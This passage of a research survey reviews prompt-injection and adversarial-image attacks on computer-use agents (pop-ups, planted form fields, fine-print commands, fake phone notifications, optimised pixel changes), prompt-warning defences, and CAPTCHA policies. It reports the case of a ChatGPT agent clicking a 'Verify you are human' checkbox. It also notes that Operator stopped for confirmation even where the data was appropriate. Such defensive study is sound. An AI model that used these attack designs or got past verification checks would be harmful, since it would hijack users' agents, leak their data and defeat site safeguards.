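A better remedy is to report how often the agent succeeds when there is no attack. Evtimov and colleagues report rates of 2% to 21%, but for a different and harder set of tasks, so readers can't use them to tell which of the 84 attacks an agent was able to carry out. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by pairing every attack with a harmless task that requires the same interaction with the page. A failed attack counts as a defence only if the agent can complete the paired harmless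 task.

Pairing each attack with a harmless task can change which agent looks safer. For example, two agents might each face 100 attacks. The first can do 90 of the harmless tasks and carries out 30 attacks, while the second can do 40 and carries out 20. The second looks safer when all attacks are counted, because 20% succeed, compared with 30% for the first. If we count only the attacks paired with tasks each agent can do, and all its successful attacks are among them, the rate is 33% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

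Checking that an agent can do the user's task, as Liao and colleagues did for every agent, isn't enough, because the attacker's task may be harder. In attacks meant to leak files, GPT-4o tried to do so in 73% of cases on the file-sharing service and 88% on the forum, but it never succeeded. No other agent succeeded on those two platforms either. Liao and colleagues attribute this to limited ability, since leaking a file takes many steps. But the runs also ended after 10 steps, which could have cut off attacks that the agents would otherwise have finished.

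Without attack-free runs, testers may also blame an attacker for harm that the agent would have done anyway. Wu and colleagues included cases with no planted instruction or deceptive design, and some agents still behaved unsafely. They report an overall success rate of 32.55% against open-source agent frameworks, but that figure includes cases in which the user has bad intentions, so it isn't a rate for hostile screen content alone.

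An agent can carry out an attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task, so checking whether the task was done is a poor way to detect an attack. When Liao and colleagues started Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the normal starting point, both agents completed the user's task every time an attack succeeded. In one AgentHijack run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program its user wanted.

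## Which pop-ups, notifications and page text mislead agents?

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, drew pop-ups over the screens of working agents, which clicked on them 86% of the time on average. The researchers tested five 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that runs on a virtual desktop, and 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, which uses copies of websites. Some agents received only screenshots. Others, known as Set-of-Mark agents, received screenshots with a number on each clickable element, along with the accessibility tree, a text outline of the interface that screen readers use.

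| Setting (average of five models) | Steps on which the agent clicked the pop-up | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshots only | 93.0% | 15.2% | 3.2% |
| OSWorld, Set-of-Mark | 92.4% | 35.6% | 6.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark | 73.1% | 53.3% | 45.8% |

Zhang, Yu and Yang also report that pop-ups cut task success by 47% in relative terms, from about 35% of tasks to 18%. This fall reflects lost time more than harm, because the software discarded every click on a pop-up and the agent only wasted a step. OSWorld agents had 15 steps and often ran out, while VisualWebArena agents had 30 and could finish more than half of their tasks within five. Task success understates the danger, because one click on a real page might open a fake login form or start a download.

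The 86% figure is a share of steps, which can be very different from the share of tasks. In one later test, GPT-4-Turbo clicked the pop-up on only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. Long tasks help an attacker who needs only one click, just as repeated attempts help a CAPTCHA solver.

### What made the pop-up work

The main test assumed a very well-informed attacker, who knew what the user had asked for and exactly where the pop-up would appear. The pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request, a direction to click on a particular spot, and a button label. For Set-of-Mark agents, it also had a hidden text description. Zhang, Yu and Yang then changed these features one at a time, using GPT-4-Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena (all figures are percentages of steps):

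| Change to the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshots only | OSWorld, Set-of-Mark | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| A virus warning in place of the user's request | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| A guess at the user's request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| A direction to click "here", without a position | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| No hidden description | – | 68.1 | 42.9 |
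| No text at all | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The words in the pop-up attracted the agents, since they almost never clicked on a blank box. The blank box still lowered task completion on OSWorld, where the Set-of-Mark agent completed 38% of tasks with it and 52% without it. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement reduced clicks somewhat, but agents still clicked it on more than 55% of steps in every setting.

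The average over the three settings fell from 82% to 32% when the attacker had to guess the user's request from the rest of the screen. A stranger who buys advertising space usually has to guess, so the 86% is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary attacker could expect.

Giving the pop-up's exact position mattered mainly for the agent that saw only screenshots, probably because GPT-4-Turbo was bad at grounding. It had trouble finding the pop-up without the coordinates that the pop-up supplied. In one example, the model wrote that it would click on an airline's departure field, but its click landed on the pop-up. A newer model with better grounding might rely less on coordinates it reads off the screen, but it might also find the pop-up more easily when told to click "here".

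### Forms and fine print that collect private data

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) attacked the forms that agents fill in. The attacker adds a copy of a field, such as the one for a recipient's name, and labels it as the right place for that information. The researchers tested this on saved pages with the SeeAct agent framework, using 177 steps from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites. Without an attack, GPT-4V completed 78% of the steps correctly. It typed the private data into the copy in 70% of steps when the copy was just above the original field, and in 4% when it was at the bottom of the page.

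These fields are transparent, so a person wouldn't see them, but the agent finds them in the page's code. SeeAct's model first decides what to do from the screenshot alone, then uses the code to find where to do it. Invisible text could therefore make the agent type the name in the wrong field, but couldn't change its decision to type a name. Invisible text never worked when the attacker wanted the user's entire request, such as a full travel plan. Making the text faintly visible raised the success rate to as much as 16% for GPT-4V, but the rate stayed at zero for two open-weight models.

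Evtimov and colleagues object that whoever controls a page can collect what visitors type anyway, and this objection applies to the 70% success rate. Liao, Mo and colleagues reply that the full request is different, since the user gives it to the agent and never types it on the page. That is fair, but it defends only the attack on the full request, which worked at most 16% of the time.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, used text that people can see but rarely read. They adapted 39 tasks from 19 real websites and applied six kinds of manipulation to each, one per page, which made 234 pages. In fine-print injection, a privacy policy pops up before the agent finishes, and a command in the policy leads the agent to hand over data the task doesn't need. They tested OpenAI's Operator, five models in Browser-Use, and people on the same tasks. Each agent had a fictional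 user's details, including a credit score and a health insurance number, and a prompt to be careful with privacy.

| Manipulation | Operator | Five models in Browser-Use | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command inside a privacy policy | 17.9% | 41.0–74.4% | 89.7% |
| Field that asks for irrelevant private data | 7.7% | 17.9–76.9% | 74.4% |
| Link to a phishing page | 0% | 2.6–38.5% | 38.5% |
| Paid subscription already switched on | 74.4% | 87.2–100% | 76.9% or 35.9% |
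| Emotional appeal to switch on a paid subscription | 0% | 0–2.6% | 69.2% or 66.7% |
| Link that freezes the page | 0% | 0–17.9% | 10.3% |

(Two cells hold two figures because the results table and the text of the April 2025 version disagree.)

Agents left the subscription switch as they found it because it had nothing to do with their task. This explains why they nearly always fell for the trick where the subscription was already on, which cost the user money, and almost never for the one where it was off. The near-zero rates are therefore not good evidence that agents resist emotional appeals.

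Operator's 74.4% attack success rate (29 of 39 tasks) is doubtful. An attack was supposed to count only if the subscription was still on when the agent submitted the form, but Operator completed only 16 of these tasks. At least 13 of the successful attacks therefore came from tasks it didn't complete, where the user may not have ended up with a subscription. Operator's attack rates were low elsewhere, but it stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it met possibly sensitive data, even where the data was appropriate, and it completed only 26% to 51% of tasks, depending on the manipulation.

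### A screen that changes before the agent acts

A phone notification can appear at any time, including after the agent has taken its screenshot, whereas a web pop-up is usually already on the page when the agent arrives. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent text messages to emulated Android phones while agents worked on 61 easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The messages claimed that the task was already finished. The notification bar covers an average of 13.4% of a phone screen, where it often hides the search bar, compared with 1.2% of a laptop screen.

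If the message arrives before the screenshot, the model reads it and may stop early. If it arrives afterwards, the model chooses a tap for a screen that no longer exists, and the tap may land on the notification. There is plenty of time for this. The models took about 3 to 12 seconds on average to respond, while the notification took about 1.2 seconds to appear. GPT-4o, working from screenshots and the accessibility tree, had these results:

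| When notifications arrived | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No notifications | – | 61% |
| Before the screenshot | 59% | 39% |
| Between the screenshot and the action | 25% | 34% |
| Both | 72% | 20% |

The late notifications had a much lower attack success rate but did at least as much damage to the user's task, so a false message can disrupt a task without misleading the agent.

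GLM-4V-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the study's highest attack success rate, 93%, when notifications arrived at both times, but it completed only 13% of the tasks without any attack. Its completion rate is also a poor measure of the damage. Some tasks, such as turning on Wi-Fi, were already done when the agent started, so an agent that believed the message and stopped got credit for them. When Chen, Hu and colleagues removed these cases, GLM-4V-Plus's completion rate with notifications before the screenshot fell from 12% to 3%. In a version of the agent that read only text, the false message raised the model's completion rate from 3% to 8%, apparently because it ended loops in which the agent repeated itself.

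Timing matters, but these tests don't isolate its effect, because the late notifications contained the same false claim, which the agent could read in its next screenshot. Sending a harmless message at the same moment would show how much damage comes from acting on an outdated screen. Checking the screen again just before each tap would show how much of that damage is avoidable.

### Why do agents follow it?

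Content can mislead agents without being hostile. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed ten models 1,198 simulated screenshots containing distractions such as coupons, irrelevant products and other people's chat messages, and asked for the next action. GPT-4o chose a correct action 74% of the time and followed the distraction 9% of the time, averaged over four scenarios. GLM-4V followed it 28% of the time. On chat screens, where the messages described how to do something else, GPT-4V followed them in 35% of cases.

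Misreading crowded screens accounts for some errors, but GPT-4o could evidently see the right button and still choose the wrong one. Ma, Wang and colleagues gave the models a list of the available actions, so that they no longer had to find the buttons themselves. If misreading were the cause, distraction should have fallen. The list did help some models on search pages, but on the pop-up screens GPT-4o followed the distraction 26.0% of the time with the list and 6.5% without it. The rise from 16% to 76% for Qwen-VL-Chat, a small model from Alibaba, is misleading because most of its answers without the list weren't valid actions. Among its valid answers, the distracted share fell from 98% to 80%, while GPT-4o's rose from 7% to 26%.

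A more popular explanation is that the user's request and the text of a pop-up reach the model through one channel, with no reliable mark of which has authority. To test a fix, Ma, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to give priority to text behind a special marker, then put the marker on the user's goal. On chat screens, the share of cases in which the model followed the distraction fell from 61.8% to 53.6%, or nine fewer out of 110, but on pop-ups there was no improvement. This is weak evidence either way. The training was brief and used ordinary text exercises, and a stronger separation might work better. The single channel also doesn't explain why an agent follows one piece of text and ignores another.

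Relevance to the user's task explains more of that difference. Pop-ups worked much better when they repeated the user's request. In a small test with eight goals, Ma, Wang and colleagues reworded a pop-up's accept button to suit both the distraction and the user's goal, and GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5% to 39%. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) changed the user's task instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the instructions in a hostile email 97% of the time when the task was to reply to emails, and 17% of the time when it was to summarise them.

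The email result may have another explanation. An agent that is replying to email already has a reason to compose and send messages, so it may follow the hostile email because the requested action is close to what it is already doing, not because the meaning is similar. Relevance also does not explain some results. Cao and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was cautious on a copy of the BBC News site because a pop-up seemed out of place there and the task was only to summarise the news, but the same model carried out 96.5% of the attacks on that site when running in Browser-Use.

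Other explanations remain conjecture. Chen, Ma and colleagues argue that fine-print injection works because agents give all visible text equal weight, while people notice large buttons and skip small print. They didn't test this by varying the size or position of the print. It also can't explain why two of the models they tested, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, followed the fine print in 59% and 72% of cases, since both accept only text and can't see how large the print is.

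### Telling the agent to be careful

A warning in the prompt is the easiest defence to add, and most of these studies tested one. When Zhang, Yu and Yang told agents to ignore pop-ups, the click rates went from 93.3% to 95.9%, from 91.8% to 93.4% and from 62.1% to 60.3%. They suspect that the agents couldn't tell a pop-up from any other part of the screen. A more specific warning, which also told agents to ignore clicking instructions, lowered the rates to 52.0%, 72.3% and 60.2%, but it could also make an agent ignore instructions that it needs, such as those on a form.

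Repeating the warning at every step worked better. GPT-4-Turbo then clicked on a pop-up in 32% of OSWorld tasks. But a minor change to the pop-up's wording, made without any systematic search for a better attack, raised that to 44%. The agent completed only 8% to 10% of its tasks in these tests, compared with 18% without pop-ups.

Warnings worked no better in the other studies. Liao, Mo and colleagues tried three against planted fields, and attacks succeeded at nearly the same rates as without them. They think the labels looked too much like ordinary guidance. Chen, Hu and colleagues told phone agents to ignore notifications unrelated to the goal, but attack success rates rose for more models than they fell for. In VPI-Bench, a warning helped some combinations of model and website and hurt others.

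WASP is an exception, because a warning halved the rate at which attacks diverted GPT-4o. The effect of a warning depends so much on the model and the attack that a developer can't assume a warning that worked in one test will work in another.

### Would people resist the same content?

Zhang, Yu and Yang assume that experienced users would recognise their pop-ups and ignore them. Cao and colleagues describe their attacks as typically easy for people to detect, but neither team measured this. CAPTCHA benchmarks usually include a human score, but of these six studies, only Chen, Ma and colleagues report how people did on the same pages as the agents. Without a human score, a high attack success rate shows that an agent is unsafe, but not that it is more easily fooled than its user.

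Chen, Ma and colleagues recruited 39 adults in the United States online and had each complete six tasks. When the privacy policy with the hidden command appeared, 38 of them accepted it and 35 went on to enter private data that the task didn't need. Because the sample is small, the second figure is compatible with a true rate between about 76% and 97%.

This doesn't mean that people are more vulnerable to fine print than agents. An agent failed if it carried out the command in the policy. A person failed by agreeing to the policy and then entering inappropriate data, which doesn't require reading the command at all. Most of them probably didn't read it. The participants were also using a fictional person's data and received $3 for finishing, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with their own credit score to protect. (The instructions did ask them to avoid privacy violations.)

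The comparison is fairer for the subscription switches, where the same rule applied to people and agents. People were far more likely than agents to give in to an emotional appeal. Two different figures were published for how many people missed a subscription that was already on. People did much better than any agent if the correct figure is 35.9%, but about as badly as Operator if it is 76.9%.

People's poor performance makes it risky to rely on the user to catch an agent's mistakes. However, the participants did the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent. A supervisor has less to do and might notice more, or might stop paying attention. Even an attentive user could miss EIA's transparent fields. Liao, Mo and colleagues show five example pages on which the planted field makes little or no visible difference.

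### Do the early rates still hold?

VPI-Bench includes a later model than the other five studies. Cao and colleagues built 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. The attacks arrive as pop-ups on the first three sites and as messages on the others, and the attacker doesn't know the user's request. Some cases involve only the browser, while others also involve files and commands on the computer. These are the shares of attacks that agents completed, averaged over three runs (all figures are percentages):

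| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messaging | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Browser-Use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, Browser-Use | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Browser-Use | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |

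GPT-5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o but was no safer on any of the five sites. On the BBC site, it completed more attacks mostly because it was more competent. GPT-4o attempted 94.7% of the attacks there and completed about half, while GPT-5 attempted all of them and completed nearly all.

The framework seems to matter more than the year of release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost every pop-up attack in Browser-Use but at most 37% in Anthropic's own framework. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Anthropic's training against injection and an extra layer of protection in its framework. Training alone can't explain the gap, because the model is the same in both frameworks. The extra layer may explain it, but so may differences in the test cases, since the computer-use cases often required more than a browser can do. On messages and email, Anthropic's framework had no visible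 advantage.

The 86% from 2024 therefore shouldn't be quoted as the rate for current agents, but newer models can still be misled. Results from 2026 come from different tests with different attacks, and they are mixed. Most of the attacks Gemini 3 Pro encountered on MobileWorldSafety succeeded, while attacks in RedTeamCUA succeeded much less often against Claude Opus 4.6 than against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

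## Can an altered image take control of an agent?

An attacker can also mislead an agent with a picture that looks ordinary to a person. The attacker uses an optimisation program to find slight changes in pixel colour that push a particular model towards a chosen output. AgentHijack used such images. Unlike a pop-up, the image contains no text for a user or a filter to notice.

Most of these attacks solve a version of one problem:

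$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,s)}\big[\log p_\theta\big(a^{*}\mid u,\ s\oplus(x+\delta)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, and $s\oplus(x+\delta)$ is the screen with the altered image on it. The user's request is $u$, the attacker's chosen action is $a^{*}$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that action. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to make $a^{*}$ as likely as possible, on average, over the requests and screens the agent might encounter. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the change to any colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 8/255 a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

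Working out which changes help normally requires the model's weights, so most of these attacks are white-box.

### High success rates under favourable conditions

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena. The attacker is a seller or forum user who can alter one image that covers less than 5% of the page. Some attacks mislead the agent about a fact, such as a product's colour, and others make it take an action, such as adding a product to the cart. The agents ran on GPT-4V or GPT-4o, whose weights are secret, but also used a captioner, a small open model that describes each image in words. The researchers attacked only the captioner and got their own text into 92% of the captions.

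Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked the decision-making model directly. They put an altered image on a Windows desktop background or in a social media post, where it took up about a seventh of the screen. The image made the model write a complete harmful program for the agent framework to run. One program filled the computer's memory, and another opened a pornographic website.

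*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), later published as *WebInject*, describes an attack that alters pixels across a web page to make an agent click on a point the attacker has chosen. The attack assumes that the attacker controls the whole page.

In the attack by Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, known as PRAC, a seller alters one product photo in a row of five. The seller doesn't know where the photo will appear, so there is no fixed click to aim for. PRAC instead increases the share of the model's visual attention that goes to the photo. (Attention scores determine how heavily each part of the input counts when the model produces its next word.)

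| Study | Models | Weights the attacker needs | Comparison | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4V and GPT-4o | The captioner's only | 40% with readable text (GPT-4o) | 67% (GPT-4V), 31% (GPT-4o) |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision | The model's | 0% on new screens for images made for one screen | 75–100% on new screens |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open models | The model's | 6–35% for the best pop-up against each model | 96–98% |
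| Seip and Hein | Four open models | The model's | 20.7% with the unaltered photo | 83.7% |

An agent choosing at random among five products would pick the attacker's 20% of the time, so PRAC's effect is about 63 percentage points above chance. The agent also had little reason to prefer another product, because all five fitted the request and the shop showed no prices. On an imitation of a holiday rental site, with eight listings that showed prices and ratings, the agent chose the attacker's listing 50.5% of the time with the altered photo and 11.2% with the original. The photo was also smaller there, so the extra information may not be the only reason the attack succeeded less often.

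WebInject probably outperformed pop-ups partly because the pop-ups it was compared with were weak. The pop-ups used by Zhang, Yu and Yang succeeded far more often, although they were tested on larger models and relied on knowledge of the user's request. The two studies that compared altered images with written instructions on similar pages had opposite results. In one, readable text worked better than an altered image against GPT-4o. In the other, set in the PRAC shop, the altered image worked better, and a written instruction on the photo succeeded only 35.5% of the time.

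### From the attacker's file to the agent's screenshot

An altered image must still work after any processing it undergoes before reaching the model. Resizing is the easiest change to deal with because the attacker can allow for it in advance. Aichberger and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both included an approximation of the model's resizing step in their optimisation. JPEG compression and blurring greatly weakened PRAC, but Seip and Hein recovered much of the loss from compression by allowing for it in advance too.

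Monitors are also an obstacle, because each type has a colour profile that changes the page's colours before they appear in a screenshot. When Wang and colleagues put changes designed for a screenshot into the page itself, the attack never worked. Their own method imitates the profile, but in the main tests they optimised each page for a single monitor and tested it on that same monitor. Success fell slightly as they added more monitors. An agent in a cloud browser may not have this protection, since it needs no physical monitor.

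Changes in position and surrounding content are harder to plan for. The images that Aichberger and colleagues made for a single screen always worked on that screen but never on a new one. Images made for 12 requests and 12 screens at once also worked on new requests and screens, every time if the model always chose its most likely next word and 75% to 90% of the time if it sampled its words at random. But the new screens were similar to the old ones. Desktop icons moved but never covered the image, and the altered post always came first in the feed. When the agent first had to open a browser and find the post, the images worked on new screens 38% to 67% of the time.

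Scrolling also moves an image, and the AgentHijack test of nearby positions showed that even a small move can make an attack fail.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, made these changes the centre of their test. They point out that two identical searches on the Chinese shopping site JD.com can show the same photo in different places, among different products and banners. They built imitations of six real websites on which the altered image's position and surroundings varied. The attack was supposed to make the agent open a particular web address. Their own method, Chameleon, trains the image on many simulated pages and encourages the model to attend to it. These are the average success rates over the six sites:

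| Model | Image optimised without a page around it | Method of Aichberger and colleagues | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

A method that scored 75% to 100% in its original tests scored no more than about 11% here. Differences in the models and in how well a rival team implemented the method may explain part of the gap. Chameleon did little better when Seip and Hein tested a simplified version in the PRAC shop. The altered photo was chosen 31.1% of the time, only ten points more than the unaltered one. Researchers have more reason to tune their own attack than a competitor's, so low scores for a rival method deserve some scepticism.

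Chameleon's own scores may also depend on changes that people could see, because it allows colour values to move by up to 32/255, four times PRAC's limit. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise of up to 8/255 to uploaded pictures. It cut the attack's success rate against LLaVA on one site from 60.75% to 11.84%, but they reject it as a general solution because it visibly degrades the pictures. If noise of that size is visible, changes up to four times as large probably are too.

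PRAC shows that an attack can still be strong when the surroundings change, even within the tighter limit. Its 83.7% figure averages over all five positions and over products the attacker hadn't seen. But the shop's layout stayed the same, and getting an agent to prefer one suitable shirt is easier than getting it to write out an unrelated web address.

### Do captions, reflection and search make agents safer?

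Some of the components that developers add to make an agent more capable can also detect attacks. But any component that processes the attacker's content is another target.

Attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeeded 31% of the time when it used a separate open-weight captioner. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attacker had no access to the captioner's weights and had to optimise the image against CLIP, a family of open models that match pictures with text. The success rate fell to 19%, and without captions it was 10%.

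Wu and colleagues then added two other components to the agent with the open captioner. The first was an evaluator, which reads the agent's whole run and either accepts it or writes a criticism and sends the agent back for one more try. The second was a search procedure, in which the model proposes several actions and a scoring component picks one. The researchers gave each component either clean or corrupted captions:

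| GPT-4o agent | Only the main model attacked | Only the added component attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added component | 31% | – | – |
| With evaluator | 25% | 8% | 36% |
| With search | 26% | 8% | 38% |

A clean evaluator helped by rejecting some of the hijacked runs. It accepted hijacked first attempts in 18% of tasks, and second attempts added another 7%. A corrupted evaluator accepted more hijacked runs, rejected some sound ones, and steered the agent towards the attacker's goal on the second try. In practice, the agent and evaluator usually look at the same page, so the last column is more realistic unless the developer keeps them apart.

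These differences are small. With 200 independent attacks on each agent, chance alone would produce gaps of five to seven points roughly 15% to 30% of the time. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the agents faced the same tasks. The 8% in the middle column is better evidence that an added component creates a new weakness, because the main model there received only clean captions.

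Later results on reflection are mixed. Asking the model to reconsider its choice lowered PRAC's success against Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 66.6%, but hardly changed it for GLM-4.6V. Aichberger and colleagues propose a checker that receives only the user's request and the next action, so that the image can't influence it. Zhang and colleagues tested an external checker that compares each action with the request. In one setting it reduced attack success from 43.75% to 36.42%, but it also blocked some harmless actions. Such a checker would help little against PRAC, because buying any one of the five suitable products matches the user's request.

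### Open models and closed ones

An image made for one model often works on close relatives of that model. Seip and Hein tested their photos on four models that other developers had made by training Qwen3-VL or GLM-4.6V further. The success rate barely changed on three of them. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell to between 35% and 58%, still well above chance. So a company that builds its agent on an open model can't rely on keeping its own version secret to protect it. The attacker doesn't need to know which open model the company started from either, since the success rate of a single photo optimised for three models at once was only 5 to 24 points lower than that of photos made for each model.

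Transfer is much less reliable beyond closely related models, and sometimes fails even among them. In the results Aichberger and colleagues report, one image worked at least 92% of the time on the Llama 3.2 models it was optimised on, but failed on another model in the same series. Chameleon images transferred moderately well among Qwen2-VL and two models derived from it. Their success rate was zero in both directions between those three models and LLaVA, which has a different design and different training data.

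There is little direct evidence about closed models. Wang and colleagues didn't test any, because they lacked the computing power to optimise against enough substitute models. Seip and Hein tried Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, which chose the altered product about as often as the original. The main evidence that closed models are vulnerable comes from attacks on GPT-4o that succeeded 10% and 19% of the time without access to any of the agent's components. Those results date from 2024, and when Seip and Hein tried the same method on their four open models, it did no better than an unaltered photo (19.7% compared with 20.7%). In a simulated test, Wu and colleagues found that the method worked better when the image filled more of the screen and no text described it, so phone apps may be more exposed than crowded shopping pages.

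The highest success rates in these studies therefore apply to open models, their close relatives, and closed models that depend on an open component such as a captioner. They shouldn't be quoted as rates for the agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. The studies also don't show that those agents are safe, because the two closed models in the PRAC test are small versions that may not behave like the larger ones.

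Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. This is a good reason to worry about widely used open models, because an attacker can test an image on a private copy and publish it only once it works. The argument is weaker for closed models, because an image that doesn't transfer to them may fail for every user. For now, an attacker trying to mislead a closed agent has more reason to use text that the agent can read.

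## Should an agent solve a CAPTCHA, and can a fake one mislead it?

A CAPTCHA is an instruction on a web page that blocks the agent's task until the agent obeys, and so is an attacker's imitation of one. When the ticket-buying agent reaches the login page and sees a box asking it to prove that it is human, the screenshot alone may not show whether the ticket seller or someone else put the box there. What the agent does next depends on its skill and on what its developer has decided it should do about CAPTCHAs.

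### What developers want their agents to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want the user involved, but they disagree about who should solve the puzzle.

OpenAI's rules for developers divide risky actions into three levels. For some, such as getting past a paywall or a browser's security warning, the user has to take over. For others, including solving CAPTCHAs, deleting data and confirming payments, the agent may act but has to ask immediately beforehand. For the rest, such as logging in or passing an age check, permission in the user's original request is enough. An agent told to "solve any CAPTCHA you meet" should therefore still ask before each one. The first level covers "website safety barriers", which arguably include CAPTCHAs, so it's not obvious why OpenAI lets the agent solve them at all.

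OpenAI says its earlier Computer-Using Agent also asked for confirmation before responding to CAPTCHA forms. The company's current consumer product is more restrictive. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, warns that a task may stop at a CAPTCHA and that ChatGPT can return the page to the user.

When Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, operates the Chrome browser and encounters a CAPTCHA or a login page, it pauses and asks the user to handle it.

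Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists bypassing CAPTCHAs as a potentially high-risk action, along with compromising security and controlling medical devices. Developers can choose whether the agent refuses such actions or asks the user first. The sample instructions in Google's developer guide tell the model never to solve a CAPTCHA, "even if you are capable", but also to ask the user to confirm before solving one. A model could reasonably interpret this as either a ban or a requirement to ask.

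These policies apply to particular products and set-ups, and other software can override them. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, solves CAPTCHAs by default, though developers can turn this off. OpenAI lists it among the hosted browsers that developers can connect to its models. If the default is left on, Browserbase could solve a CAPTCHA before the model has a chance to ask the user. A developer who wants to follow OpenAI's rule therefore has to enforce it in the browser as well as in the model's instructions.

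### The checkbox of July 2025

The best-known case of an agent passing a human check involves OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. In the month it launched, Tom's Hardware reported that it had clicked a "Verify you are human" checkbox and described the action in its running commentary. The checkbox belonged to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic. The claim rests on screenshots from Reddit. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, reports no independent verification and no confirmed harm.

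Even if the screenshots are genuine, they provide little evidence that the agent can solve puzzles, because clicking a checkbox takes almost no visual skill. Cloudflare's system checks mouse movements, click timing and the browser's technical fingerprint, according to the German news site WinFuture, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The agent may have passed because its browser session looked acceptable, and an agent that is better at interpreting images might fail the same check.

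The case is better evidence about policy. If the agent clicked without asking, it treated stating that it was human as just another step in the task. But the case can't show what OpenAI's agents do now, because the company has since withdrawn the product, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

### How does a refusal score?

An agent earns no credit for asking the user under either Open CaptchaWorld's Pass@1 or HLL's success formula. Song and colleagues write that an HLL run continues until the agent submits an answer, uses up its allowed actions or runs out of time. An agent that stops to ask for confirmation gets no reply and submits nothing, so it scores zero. An agent that strictly followed OpenAI's rule would fail every puzzle unless the researchers' software confirmed each one on the user's behalf.

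Suppose an agent declines a share $r$ of puzzles and solves a share $q$ of those it tries. Then

$$\text{Pass@1} = (1-r)\,q$$

A score of 40% could come from an agent that attempts every CAPTCHA and solves 40%, or from one that declines half and solves 80% of the rest. The difference matters to a site owner because an attacker may be able to get around refusals with a different prompt or framework, but can't as easily make the agent better at solving CAPTCHAs.

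In some cases, published results rule out refusal as the main reason models fail CAPTCHAs. In the CAPTCHAARENA test, GPT-5.4 almost always submitted an answer, so it can't have refused many puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash left one in seven unsubmitted and can't have refused many more than that. In HLL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typed every distorted code correctly but solved 17.5% of the sums and logic problems. A model that refused all CAPTCHAs on principle wouldn't have typed the codes, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 could in theory have refused only some kinds of puzzle.

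A high score can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of HLL's puzzles on clean pages, but users of Anthropic's Claude Code can't expect nine out of ten logins to go through unattended, because the product pauses at the first one.

For the user, a pause isn't the same as a failure. If the person takes over and passes with probability $h$, the share of puzzles that someone gets past is

$$(1-r)\,q + r\,h$$

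An agent that always hands CAPTCHAs to its user has a Pass@1 of zero. But if the user is present and does as well as people did on Open CaptchaWorld, the pair gets past 93.3% of the puzzles, compared with 40% for o3 alone. If the user is at the keyboard only half the time, the pair still gets past about 47%. Handing over is no longer an advantage once the agent is nearly as good as its user, and it never helps with tasks that must run overnight.

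### Whose permission does the agent need?

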